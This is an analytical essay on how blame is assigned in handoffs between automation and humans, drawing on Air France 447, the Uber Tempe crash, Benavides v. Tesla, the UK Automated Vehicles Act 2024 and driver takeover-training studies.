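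Handoffs between the people on board went badly too. Before the captain left, the co-pilot who was flying briefed his colleague on the turbulence, the clouds and the radio contacts, and the investigators thought he had passed on the necessary facts. But the captain gave no instructions for crossing the storms, and he never told the two men together which of them was in charge. Implicitly, it was the one flying, who had 2,936 hours of experience to his colleague's 6,547. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced man gradually took the lead, though neither of them said so. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, he took control, and the other pilot took it back almost at once without a word. When the captain returned, they told him that they had lost control and had "tried everything". He had not seen how the trouble began and had no time to ask.

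The human sender and the machine sender on this flight both left out something important. The BEA treated the captain's omission gently, calling the timing of his rest open to challenge but understandable, since most of the airline's captains rested at that point and he had no reason to expect an unusual crossing.

### Elish's reading and the official report

Elish uses this crash as one of her main examples of a moral crumple zone. She argues that the pilots took the blame for a failure that automation, training and cockpit design helped cause.

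The official report partly supports her. The BEA does not apportion blame, but it summarises the accident as a succession of six events. The first, the inconsistent airspeeds, concerns the aircraft, and the other five are things the crew did wrong or failed to do. A journalist who relied on that list alone would attribute the accident to pilot error.

The explanation of the six events, on the same page, mostly concerns other people. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to use the airspeed procedure. The co-pilots had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but never at high altitude and without the stream of messages they faced over the Atlantic. They had not been trained to fly by hand at that height either. The investigators also looked at other crews that had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. None had carried out the emergency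 manoeuvre, and almost all those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

Comparison with other crews is about the best evidence of whether a duty was achievable. If trained pilots routinely fail to do something, the fault probably lies with their training or equipment, and by Porter and colleagues' standard the case against these two is weaker. Some of the case remains, because the earlier crews had kept their aircraft close to their flight paths. The BEA could explain the co-pilot's first sharp pull on the stick as the effect of surprise, but not why he kept pulling. It offers five possible reasons and does not choose between them.

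Elish's account therefore fits the six-item summary better than it fits the investigation behind it. That may be enough for her purposes, since the public mostly reads summaries.

### Seventeen years in the French courts

The pilots died in the crash, so the criminal case was against the airline and the manufacturer. Investigating judges dismissed the case in August 2019, a chamber of the appeal court sent it for trial in May 2021, and the trial court acquitted both companies in April 2023 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). The trial judges accepted that the companies had been imprudent in some ways but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026).

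On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. It fined each €225,000, the maximum, and ordered them to pay the costs of the proceedings.

The Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) lists the faults behind the convictions. Airbus should have displayed a message in the first seconds explaining the cause of the failure. It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. It had classed the loss of airspeed as "major" when a rating of "dangerous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft, and it had been slow to warn airlines about icing incidents. Air France had not trained its crews for this situation and had made too little use of their reports of similar incidents in 2008 and 2009.

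Much of this repeats the BEA's explanatory factors, so the companies were convicted largely on weaknesses that investigators had described fourteen years earlier. Airbus argued that the pilots' errors alone had caused the crash, and that they were an intervening cause that broke the chain between its own conduct and the deaths. The court rejected this. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026), the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said that the trial court had overlooked "the causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". If poor training and a missing message make a mistake likely, the mistake is one of their effects and can hardly break the chain between them and the deaths.

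The court and the investigators, the BEA, disagree about when it became too late to save the aircraft. The court cited experts who believed it was still recoverable at 35,000 feet. The BEA thought it was doubtless too late by the time the captain returned, when the aircraft was at about that height. If the court is right, the missing stall procedure matters more, but the crew also had longer to save the aircraft.

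AFP also reported that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". This goes further than the list of faults, in which each fault contributed to the deaths indirectly but certainly, leaving room for somebody else to have contributed more directly. Because the court could not convict the pilots, it did not have to decide how much of the fault was theirs, and its phrase is not a finding that they flew well.

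In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the convictions as an essential step in recognising who was responsible. Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for criminal cases, which reviews points of law. In *AF447 Flight* (2026), Airbus correctly pointed out that the judgment contradicts the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions at the first trial. Lawyers with the same evidence reached opposite conclusions about whether the companies had caused the crash, so jurors can disagree about a handoff without being careless.

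No French court had convicted either company when Elish published her article in 2019. The convictions make the crash a weaker example of her thesis for as long as they stand. They also fit her account of the Therac-25, where a long inquiry moved attention from the operators to the manufacturer. In both cases, the people who built the system took much of the blame only after someone had studied it for months or years.

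### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise the system, was in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash from the car's sensors and cameras.

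| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 miles an hour | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back from braking for one second, without an alert | Looking down |
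| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off because Vasquez has turned the wheel | Steers left |

(Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.)

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it also discarded the record of where she had been. So it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still or travelling along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

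Uber's engineers programmed the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only make the collision less severe, the system sounded an alert and slowed the car gently.

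Uber's system turned off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the system was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times with that braking on, slightly varying Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The car missed her in 17 of the simulations and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real odds would have been somewhat worse.

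### Did the car hand over control?

The car handed control to Vasquez 19 minutes before the crash, although people often describe the crash itself as a failed handoff. The car warned her that the system was disengaging, she took the wheel three seconds later, and after another ten seconds she switched the system back on.

Nothing like that happened before the collision. The system predicted the crash 1.2 seconds ahead and was designed to rely on Vasquez to step in, but it gave her no signal at that point. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than four metres from Herzberg. The shortest average response time that Liang and colleagues found in their review of takeovers was 0.69 seconds, more than three times the time left before impact. Vasquez took control when the car was about 35 centimetres from Herzberg. She had looked up before the alert, so she was probably reacting to what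 she saw.

Vasquez's job was to watch the road throughout, so this was a missed intervention. If the car had instead handed control to her in the last second, nobody could fairly have blamed her. Unlike Awad's monitor, she had not been looking. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking at the lower part of the centre console, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data show that she had not touched it since switching the system back on.

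The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. She becomes visible in the car's footage only about two seconds before the collision, but investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that people could see considerably better there than the footage suggests.

### One cause for the board, one defendant for the prosecutors

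The NTSB names a single probable cause, Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It says Uber contributed by assessing risks badly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about their complacency. It also lists as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona hardly oversaw the testing.

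The 19 detailed findings have a different emphasis. More than half concern Uber, while two are mainly about Vasquez's inattention. One of those two describes her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which Uber could therefore have expected. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings from the cameras pointed at the remaining operator. It had never reprimanded Vasquez, and had given her a performance award a few months before the crash. She had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving.

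Like the BEA's summary, the board's gives a person's failure first and the reasons for it later. Neither body was trying to assign fault, and American law bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in a claim for damages. Both bodies may simply have started with the last event before the harm. A newspaper reader would still think mainly about the operator.

Yavapai County took the case because Maricopa County had a conflict of interest. In March 2019 its county attorney, Sheila Polk, announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Maricopa County prosecutors then considered Vasquez's conduct, and a grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to Streetsblog SF's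 *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019).

Taken by itself, the case against Vasquez is fairly strong, because she had a duty not to put on a television programme and could have met it. She resembles the driver in Beckers and colleagues' story who reads the news on the car's screen, rather than the one whose mind wanders.

The absence of any charge against the company is harder to justify. Uber turned off a braking system that would probably have saved Herzberg, did not replace all of its functions, and left one person to do the rest. Polk gave no detailed reasons, so we can't tell whether her office thought Uber less at fault than Vasquez or only harder to convict. The first explanation could reflect a bias toward blaming the nearest human, whereas the second would reflect the rules of criminal law, as in Leicester. The lighter charge and the probation suggest that, by the end,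 the prosecutors and the judge did not hold Vasquez solely responsible for the death.

### Benavides v. Tesla

George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it while pressing the accelerator, which overrides Autopilot's control of speed. The road ended at a T-junction. The car went through it at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

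At that speed a car travels about 28 metres every second, so it would cover about 56 to 84 metres while the driver looked for a phone for two or three seconds. McGee could have prevented the crash by looking up, braking or leaving the phone where it was.

McGee was not responding to a takeover request. As in Tempe, the human is blamed for failing to supervise. But McGee was also partly driving, since his foot kept the car at speed. The case is therefore less favourable to a human driver than either of the others, and one might expect a jury to put nearly all the fault on him.

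Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla. They argued that the company let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, did too little to check that drivers were paying attention, and made the system sound more capable than it was. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. Tesla answered that he alone was responsible, and that no car of that time could have prevented the crash while he pressed the accelerator.

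### From 33 per cent to $243 million

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, and valued the harm to the victims at $129 million. McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, but under comparative fault the jury still had to assign him a share. Tesla had to pay only its own share of the $129 million.

| Part of the verdict | Calculation | Amount |
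|---|---|---|
| Compensation for all the harm | Set by the jury | $129.0 million |
| McGee's share | 67% of $129.0 million | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | 33% of $129.0 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set by the jury | $200.0 million |
| **Total that Tesla owes** | $42.6 million + $200.0 million | **$242.6 million** |

Punitive damages are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. The jury awarded them against Tesla alone, so the division of fault did not reduce them, and they make up more than four-fifths of the total. That division therefore had little effect on what Tesla owes. If the jury had put 20 per cent of the fault on Tesla, the total would have fallen by about $17 million, to $226 million. At 50 per cent, it would have been $264.5 million.

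The verdict contains two kinds of judgment that the experiments usually keep separate. The percentages work like a relative rating, and the jurors assigned the driver twice as much blame as the company. The $200 million punitive award is closer to a separate rating, because it depended on how badly the jurors thought Tesla itself had behaved. The driver's 67 per cent share, taken alone, could suggest that the jury was lenient towards Tesla. Avery's mock jurors also tended to blame the driver more when they could blame the company too, but he gave them no way to punish the company as well.

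The jurors could easily have assigned McGee more than 67 per cent of the fault. He chose to take his eyes off the road with his foot on the accelerator, in a car he was supposed to be supervising. If the jurors had a strong tendency to blame the nearest human, one would expect them to assign Tesla less than a third of the fault. However, they had heard weeks of evidence about the company, including from experts, whereas participants in the experiments read a few sentences.

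### The appeal and other Autopilot trials

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). That month, the Chamber, a business lobby, and other industry groups filed a brief asking the court to throw out the verdict. They also asked it to reject the size of the punitive award and the idea that carmakers have a duty to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for free enterprise, also filed a brief asking the court to reverse the judgment.

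The industry groups' two objections would have very different results. If the judges removed only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe $42.6 million and the jury's division of fault would stand. If they decided that Tesla had no duty to design the car differently, it might owe nothing, but that ruling would be about product design law and would not mean that the jurors had misjudged McGee.

Tesla won two earlier trials in California. In April 2023 a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to Justine Hsu, who said Autopilot had steered her car into a kerb. That October a jury in Riverside County found no manufacturing defect in a car that had left a motorway and hit a tree. The crash killed the driver, Micah Lee, and badly injured his two passengers. Tesla argued Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show that Autopilot was on.

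The three cases differ too much for their verdicts to show a change in how jurors regard automation. Hsu sought damages for a crash in a car she was supposed to be supervising, while Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had done nothing wrong. In Riverside, unlike in Miami, the two sides disputed whether Autopilot was operating. Tesla has also settled other claims before a jury could decide them. In April 2024, for example, it settled with the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died in 2018, as the trial was about to begin. A company has most reason to settle the cases it expects to lose, so the remaining verdicts are a poor guide to how jurors would have decided all the claims.

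Kevin Aziz Riad's Tesla was on Autopilot when it ran a red light in Gardena, California, in December 2019 and killed two people in another vehicle. He pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter and received two years' probation in 2023. As in Tempe, the driver faced a criminal charge, and any claim against the manufacturer went to a civil court.

### The cases as evidence of a bias

These cases show that the nearest human does not always end up with the blame. A French court convicted two companies for a crash in which the pilots had made serious mistakes, and an American jury punished a carmaker although the driver had his foot on the accelerator.

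These three accidents can't establish that people tend to blame the operator. That would require some idea of how often people do so in ordinary cases, and these three are far from ordinary. They are well known because many people died, the technology was new or the award was enormous. Crashes that an insurer settles quietly, or in which everybody accepts that the driver was at fault, rarely attract a long investigation. The same is true of the many occasions when a supervisor catches a machine's error and nothing happens.

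The outcomes also depended on who was available to blame. The Air France pilots were dead, so the criminal courts could judge only the companies. Vasquez survived and could stand trial. McGee had settled, so only Tesla was left to pay when the jury reached its verdict. If one of the Air France co-pilots had lived, French prosecutors might well have charged him, and that case could have gone much more like the one in Tempe.

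The institutions also had different tasks. The BEA and the NTSB wanted to prevent the next accident, the Paris judges had to decide whether each company had committed a crime, and the Miami jurors had to divide a sum of money. They were not rating the same people on the same scale, so comparing Vasquez's probation with Tesla's 33 per cent does not show that Arizona is harsher on humans than Florida is.

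Most importantly for comparing people with machines, none of these cases has a matching case in which a person did the machine's job. If a driving instructor watched television on a phone while a learner drove into a pedestrian, prosecutors would probably charge the instructor, and few people would call that a bias. The charge against Vasquez may therefore have had little to do with the fact that she was supervising a machine. Prosecutors might, however, have treated a driving school differently from Uber, especially if the school had disconnected the car's emergency brakes.

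Researchers could get closer to an answer by starting with crashes instead of famous trials. Since 2021, American carmakers have had to report certain serious crashes involving driver-assistance systems to the federal road safety regulator. Researchers could match those reports with similar crashes in ordinary cars, then check police and court records to see what happened to each driver. If prosecutors charged drivers more often when an assistance system had been on, even when the drivers were equally inattentive and caused the same harm, that would be much stronger evidence of bias than any single verdict.

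## The United Kingdom's rule for handing control back to a driver

Parliament tried to settle much of the argument over responsibility in advance by passing the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which covers Great Britain. In Tempe and Key Largo, that argument began after somebody had died. Under the Act, a person in a car that is driving itself will not be guilty of an offence because of how the car drives. They become answerable for the driving when they take over, or when a warning period runs out. Awad and colleagues wanted legislators, not juries, to set the standard for American cars that share control. British legislators have set such a standard, although it deals with criminal offences and not with damages.

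### The user-in-charge

The rule applies only to cars that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a car must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching it or the road in case they need to step in. The government can limit an authorisation to certain places and conditions, such as motorways in daylight.

A driver who switches on the self-driving feature becomes the *user-in-charge*, someone in a position to control the car but not controlling it. The user-in-charge cannot commit an offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", which covers everything from speeding to causing death by dangerous driving. They are still responsible for insurance, roadworthiness, secure loads, children's seatbelts, parking and tolls, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The user-in-charge must also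 be awake, fit to drive and in the driving seat, and may not use a mobile phone.

Each authorised car must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the carmaker or software developer. If the car does something that would be an offence by a human driver, the government can order this company to prevent a repetition, compensate road users or pay a penalty. The government can also suspend the car's authorisation. These sanctions are regulatory rather than criminal, though a company can commit a crime by hiding or falsifying safety information. Under a separate 2018 law, the insurer pays injured people without anyone having to prove fault, so they do not have to wait for the government to act against the company.

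### The transition demand

British law calls a takeover request a *transition demand*. It tells the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a transition period. *Regulatory scheme for automated vehicles*, the first part of the Act, obliges the government to set requirements that achieve five things, as far as is reasonably practicable:

- Anyone who may legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
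- The period is long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally throughout the period.
- The car gives a further signal when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with the situation if nobody has taken over by then.

The table shows who answers for the driving at each stage.

| Stage | The person | The company |
|---|---|---|
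| Self-driving feature off | Answers as an ordinary driver | Has no responsibility for the driving under this scheme |
| Car driving itself | Immune | Answers to the regulator |
| Demand issued, period still running | Immune | Answers to the regulator |
| Person has taken over | Answers as a driver, except for the results of what the car did earlier | Answers for what the car did earlier |
| Period over, nobody has taken over | Immunity ends | Must still ensure that the car copes safely |

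In the last stage, the person and the company can both be responsible at once. The person has lost the immunity, but the company can still face sanctions for anything the car does while its self-driving feature is on. To convict the person, prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, such as careless driving.

### A crash two seconds after the demand, and two minutes after

Suppose a car is driving itself along a motorway at 70 miles an hour while its owner reads a book. Heavy rain blocks its sensors, and it issues a transition demand with a period of ten seconds (an invented figure, because the Act does not set one). Two seconds later, the car runs into stationary traffic and kills someone.

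An owner who has not yet touched the controls is immune. The car was supposed to drive safely for the full ten seconds, so the company has to answer to the regulator.

If the owner grabbed the wheel after one second, their legal position is less certain, because they were driving at the moment of impact. Section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects them if the offence results from something the car did while it was in control, and does not also result from their own driving falling below the standard of "a careful and competent driver in the circumstances". The owner is therefore protected if nobody could have avoided the crash by the time they took over, but may not be if they swerved the wrong way.

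If the same crash happens two minutes after the demand, an owner who took over after five seconds has been driving for nearly two minutes and is responsible for the crash like any other driver. It would be hard to trace the crash back to anything the car did earlier.

An owner who never took over would normally have lost the immunity 110 seconds before the crash. But a car that is still driving itself at 70 miles an hour that long after the deadline has probably broken the requirement to deal safely with a missing driver, and if that breach causes the crash, the immunity continues. The owner who ignored the demand could therefore be in a better legal position than one who responded and then drove badly. This seemingly odd result follows from making the company responsible for what happens when people fail to respond. If the car had made a proper emergency stop and another vehicle had hit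 it, the owner who ignored the demand would have no immunity.

Defendants who claim the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the period had not ended. In a case decided by two seconds, they will therefore depend on the car's own record of when it issued the demand. If they argue that the car failed to cope safely, they only need enough evidence to raise the issue, and prosecutors must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

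Avery's participants also made some allowance for drivers who had just taken over, but the law is far more lenient at two seconds. The law also sets a sharp deadline, whereas the participants' judgments changed gradually, so a tenth of a second could decide whether someone has a defence. The advantage of a sharp deadline is that people can know it in advance, and the car has to signal when they reach it.

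### What is in force

None of these rules protects a driver yet. In the text of the Act as it stood on 11 June 2026, the authorisation scheme, the immunity and its exceptions still had no start date. Two sections had applied since 1 January 2026, extending the offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software. Most of the part on permits for self-driving taxis and buses had applied since 15 May.

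The government cannot authorise any car until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that ministers opened a consultation on a draft in June, and it was still a draft when ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) appeared in September. According to Carrilho, the government aims for full implementation in 2027. Regulations must also set the requirements that define a lawful transition demand, so some of the two-minute example depends on rules that ministers have not yet made.

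### Why the Law Commissions wanted this rule

The Act follows a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, public bodies that recommend changes to the law. Their joint 2022 report began with what they called the problem of passivity, the same loss of attention that Avery and Elish describe in people who watch machines. The commissions concluded that the law should not make unrealistic demands of such people.

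They also wanted a sharp legal line between driver assistance and self-driving, even though the technology improves gradually. A very good assistance system may look much like a self-driving one, but a person has to know whether to watch the road. It is unfair to tell someone they may look away and then hold them responsible for missing a hazard.

The Law Commissions thought it reasonable to expect a driver to respond to a clear signal. They borrowed a comparison from the engineering standard that defines the levels of automation: a person can notice a fire alarm without having been monitoring it. They recommended signals that people can feel as well as see and hear, since one person in six has impaired hearing and deaf people are allowed to drive.

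Other countries require more of the driver. German law requires the driver to take over without a demand when "obvious circumstances" call for it, and French law requires the driver to respond to police officers and emergency vehicles. The engineers' standard calls for the person in a Level 3 car to handle a burst tyre. The Law Commissions had "grave reservations" about all of these. They feared that such lists would be based on what the machine could not do rather than what an inattentive person could do, and might be used to blame people for the system's failures. This concern is very close to Elish's worry about moral crumple zones, and it led to a specific rule that the user-in-charge has no duty to take over the driving without a demand.

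### The pilot in command and the ten-second minimum

In Britain, responsibility for the driving will move with control of the car, whereas under American aviation law the pilot in command, who has "final authority" over the aircraft's operation, stays responsible when the autopilot is on.

The pilot's rule makes it clear who is in charge and leaves no deadline to argue about after a crash. But it applies to trained professionals whose job is to supervise the aircraft, usually with a colleague beside them. Someone reading in a self-driving car has a driving licence and is allowed not to watch the road. The pilot's rule would make that person responsible for hazards that the law let them ignore.

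American aviation and the British rule both rely on a takeover time. In American aviation, Elish points out, it helps clear the autopilot of blame. In Britain it protects the driver first, and the company must still plan for a driver who does not respond.

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision, sets a minimum of ten seconds for a takeover, according to the Law Commissions. The British Act does not specify a number. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 310 metres in ten seconds, and the British rule would require it to drive safely for that whole distance. The UN figure is only a technical standard for the car, while the Act determines who committed an offence if the car crashes in the ninth second.

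The Law Commissions treated ten seconds as the minimum for lane-keeping systems but declined to recommend a general figure because the evidence was too uncertain. They expected each company to propose how long a driver should have to take over and justify that period to the regulator. This puts some pressure on the regulator, since companies have a reason to propose short periods. A longer period requires the car to keep driving in conditions it may soon be unable to handle, and delays when the driver becomes responsible.

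### Is the period long enough?

The takeover studies suggest that no single notice period will suit every driver. Some respondents to the Law Commissions' consultation doubted that drivers could ever safely take over a moving vehicle without far more than ten seconds' notice.

People who respond slowly still have some protection. If a person needs 15 seconds and the period is ten, the car should spend the other five making itself safe. The Law Commissions expected it at least to come to a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing. They did not require it to leave the lane, partly because some British motorways have no hard shoulder. The arrangement protects the person from prosecution better than it prevents collisions, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is still dangerous.

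People who respond quickly may be more exposed to liability. Someone who takes the wheel after three seconds immediately loses the immunity for their own driving, even though they may not yet understand what is happening around them. Although an alarm makes people want to act, the safest course legally is to use the whole period to look around before taking over, which is probably also the safest way to drive.

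If such a driver crashes, a court will have to decide what a careful and competent driver would have done "in the circumstances". It is unclear whether those circumstances include having been absorbed in a book three seconds earlier. If they do not, the law will require a recovery that the takeover research suggests many people cannot manage. In serious cases a jury will decide, so any tendency to blame the nearest human could again affect the verdict.

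Equipment can also fail suddenly, as it did on Air France 447. A car that loses its sensors may be unable to keep driving safely for another ten seconds. It is fair that the person would keep legal immunity until taking over, but the car could still crash before then.

### Does immunity make people careless?

The government is allowed to authorise only cars that are safe when nobody is paying attention, so it matters less that immunity from prosecution might make people less attentive. The threat of prosecution also does little to keep people attentive. Vasquez looked down at her phone in Tempe even though she had no immunity.

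The immunity has a moral drawback, because the wording of the Act appears to protect a user-in-charge from any offence arising from the driving, even if they happen to look up, see a pedestrian ahead and choose not to brake. Awad's participants blamed a human monitor heavily for much the same choice, and few people would think that too harsh. An exception for people who notice a danger and deliberately ignore it would be fairer in that case. But prosecutors would then have reason to argue after any crash that the person must have seen the danger, which would bring back the uncertainty the Law Commissions wanted to remove.

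### Cars that only assist the driver

The most serious limitation is that the immunity does not cover cars with driver assistance, however capable the system is. A British driver in the same position as Vasquez or McGee would have no immunity, and neither would the daydreaming driver in Beckers and colleagues' experiment.

Assisted cars may soon be much more common. According to *2027 will be the UK's year of the self-driving car* (McNamara, 2026), Chinese carmakers are expected to sell large numbers of "L2++" cars in Europe. "L2++" is an industry label for advanced assistance that still needs supervision.

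The government's main answer is to restrict marketing. According to Simmons & Simmons, from 7 January 2027 companies may not describe an assisted car to British customers as "self-driving", "driverless" or "autonomous", though they may still advertise a feature such as "autonomous emergency braking". This should help drivers who would otherwise misunderstand what they have bought. Such misunderstanding was one of the complaints against Tesla in the Benavides case. The restriction does little for drivers who know they must watch the road but cannot keep it up for hours.

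In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price criticise laws that put a person into an automated system without considering what that person can do there. They argue that lawmakers tend to assume that adding a human combines the strengths of human and machine, when the combination can have failures of its own. They want lawmakers to decide what the human is for, such as correcting errors or bearing responsibility, and then make sure that the person can do it.

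The rule for self-driving cars does fairly well by this test. The user-in-charge's only driving task is to respond to a signal, and the law requires that the person can perceive the signal and has time to act on it. In an assisted car, the person must be ready to correct the machine's errors at any moment, a task the Law Commissions said people do badly. Extending the immunity to drivers of assisted cars would not solve this problem, because the cars are unsafe if nobody watches them. But lawmakers could give the companies that sell these cars more responsibility for foreseeable inattention, as the Miami jury did with Tesla.

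## Training people and designing systems for handoffs

A change can make handoffs safer without making the blame afterward fairer, or the reverse. If a car warns its driver ten seconds earlier, fewer drivers will crash, but jurors may be harder on those who still do because they had more time to respond. An exact log of when the car gave the warning would let a court judge the driver more accurately, but it would not prepare the next driver any better. Doctors developed the I-PASS script to reduce injuries, whereas Avery proposed educating jurors to make verdicts fairer.

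### Teaching drivers to take over

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, trained 48 new drivers to use a simulated Level 3 car. All had a 30-minute introduction and a practice drive with one takeover. A baseline group of 16 then learned only basic operation of the automation. Another 16 also had lessons on its limits, on distraction and on the driver's responsibilities, including the legal consequences in China of reacting too slowly. The last 16 had the same lessons and then practised four takeovers, with feedback on speed and accuracy after each.

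In the test, the car warned drivers of roadworks or thick fog six or ten seconds ahead, while they were doing sums or a memory task on a screen. Drivers in both trained groups took control about 0.8 seconds sooner than those in the baseline group. At 120 kilometres an hour, the speed limit on the simulated road, a car covers about 27 metres in that time.

Practice did not make drivers faster than lessons alone, but it may have helped their steering. Drivers who had practised kept about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane than the baseline group (p = .023). The researchers conclude that these drivers also steered better than the group that only had lessons, but their results show no significant difference between those two groups. Drivers who had practised found the takeovers less demanding than either of the other groups did.

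Some of the benefit may have come from drivers watching the road more before the request. While the car drove itself, the trained groups spent 11 to 13 percentage points more of their time looking at the road than the baseline group, and those who had practised completed fewer sums. That is safer, but the attraction of a Level 3 car is that nobody has to watch the road. If it is safe only when trained drivers watch anyway, it is not much different from a Level 2 car.

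Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, taught a routine called CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover". Drivers first check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards. They then assess the car's position, the road and what they will need to do next, and only then take the controls. Some of the 24 participants learned the routine from a narrated, interactive presentation, and the others read a manual like those that come with current cars. In a simulator, the car then drove itself for ten minutes and gave 60 seconds' notice of a takeover.

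| Average per driver | CHAT training | Written manual |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the notice to the first glance at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Further time before they stopped their other activity | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Mirror checks during automated driving and the takeover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes afterwards | 4.3 seconds | 2.3 seconds |

Ten of 11 drivers with CHAT training noticed a car following too closely, compared with only three of those who had read the manual. Even so, the researchers found no difference in how well the two groups drove after taking over. They suspect the takeover was too easy to reveal a difference, and they had not taught steering or braking skills. Knowing about the car behind would matter most if the driver had to brake hard, which this test did not require.

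*Light Virtual Reality systems for the training of conditionally automated vehicle drivers* (2018) reports that after training, all participants responded to the car's requests to take over in a test drive. This is encouraging, but it is a limited measure of success because a driver can respond and still drive badly.

### Why the skill fades

Wang's and Shaw's teams tested drivers only soon after training, so their results don't show whether the benefit lasts a month. Wang's team recommends follow-up tests weeks or months later.

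Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 drivers make a simulated commute in a Level 3 car on five consecutive days for *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*. The drivers' steering and speed were unsteady in the ten seconds after they took over, and about half had to look down to check that their feet were on the right pedals, according to ITS International, a trade publication. Shaw and colleagues, from the same research group, write that drivers' control of the car generally improved over the week. But each day the drivers put less effort into checking what was happening around them and carried on for longer with whatever else they were doing.

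When handoffs are rare, drivers are likely to get worse at both controlling the car after a takeover and checking their surroundings. Control improves with repetition, but a driver whose car hands over once a month gets only 12 repetitions a year, most of them easy. Checking is a habit that people drop when skipping it has no bad consequences. The training therefore wears off fastest for drivers of the most reliable cars, because those cars hand over least often.

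Airlines send pilots back to the simulator for refresher training. In the foreword to the CHAT study, Steve Gooding, director of the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, writes that pilots know they need more training for the tasks they are less likely to perform. The training also has to resemble the real emergency, and the Air France co-pilots' simulator practice did not.

Ordinary drivers have nothing similar. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that drivers often learn about new automated features from written notes in a software update, and do not have to pass a test. When Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 because drivers were misusing its automatic steering, it added more prominent alerts and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, but it did not add any training. The American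 road safety regulator opened an investigation of the update the following April.

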